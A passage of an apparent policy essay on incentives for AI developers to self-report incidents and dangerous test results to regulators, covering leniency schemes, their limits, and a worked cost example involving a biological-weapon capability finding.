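A developer that expects mild treatment after an incident might spend less on preventing one. Kaplow and Shavell propose charging those who report about what silence would have cost them on average. In the first example, that was $2 million, or 20% of $10 million. If reporting costs a developer $2 million for certain, the average cost of an incident stays the same, so the developer has just as much reason to prevent one. The regulator saves the cost of detecting that incident, and the developer avoids the risk of a much larger bill.

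A regulator that waived all penalties would weaken the incentive to take care. To limit this, the EPA can take back what a company gained from a violation, and the American aviation scheme excludes deliberate acts and recent offenders.

A regulator's leniency also binds only that regulator. LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. But customers could still leave, victims could sue, and prosecutors elsewhere could use what the developer had published.

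Part of the cost of reporting is the cost of making the model safe, which a regulator shouldn't waive. Suppose a test shows that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and reporting the result would cost the developer $8 million, including $7 million for safeguards the model needs. Leniency can reduce the cost of reporting only to $7 million. If being caught hiding the result costs $20 million, the chance of discovery needed to make the developer report falls only from 40% to 35%. For the most dangerous findings, regulators would therefore have to rely mainly on discovering them independently and on penalties for concealment.
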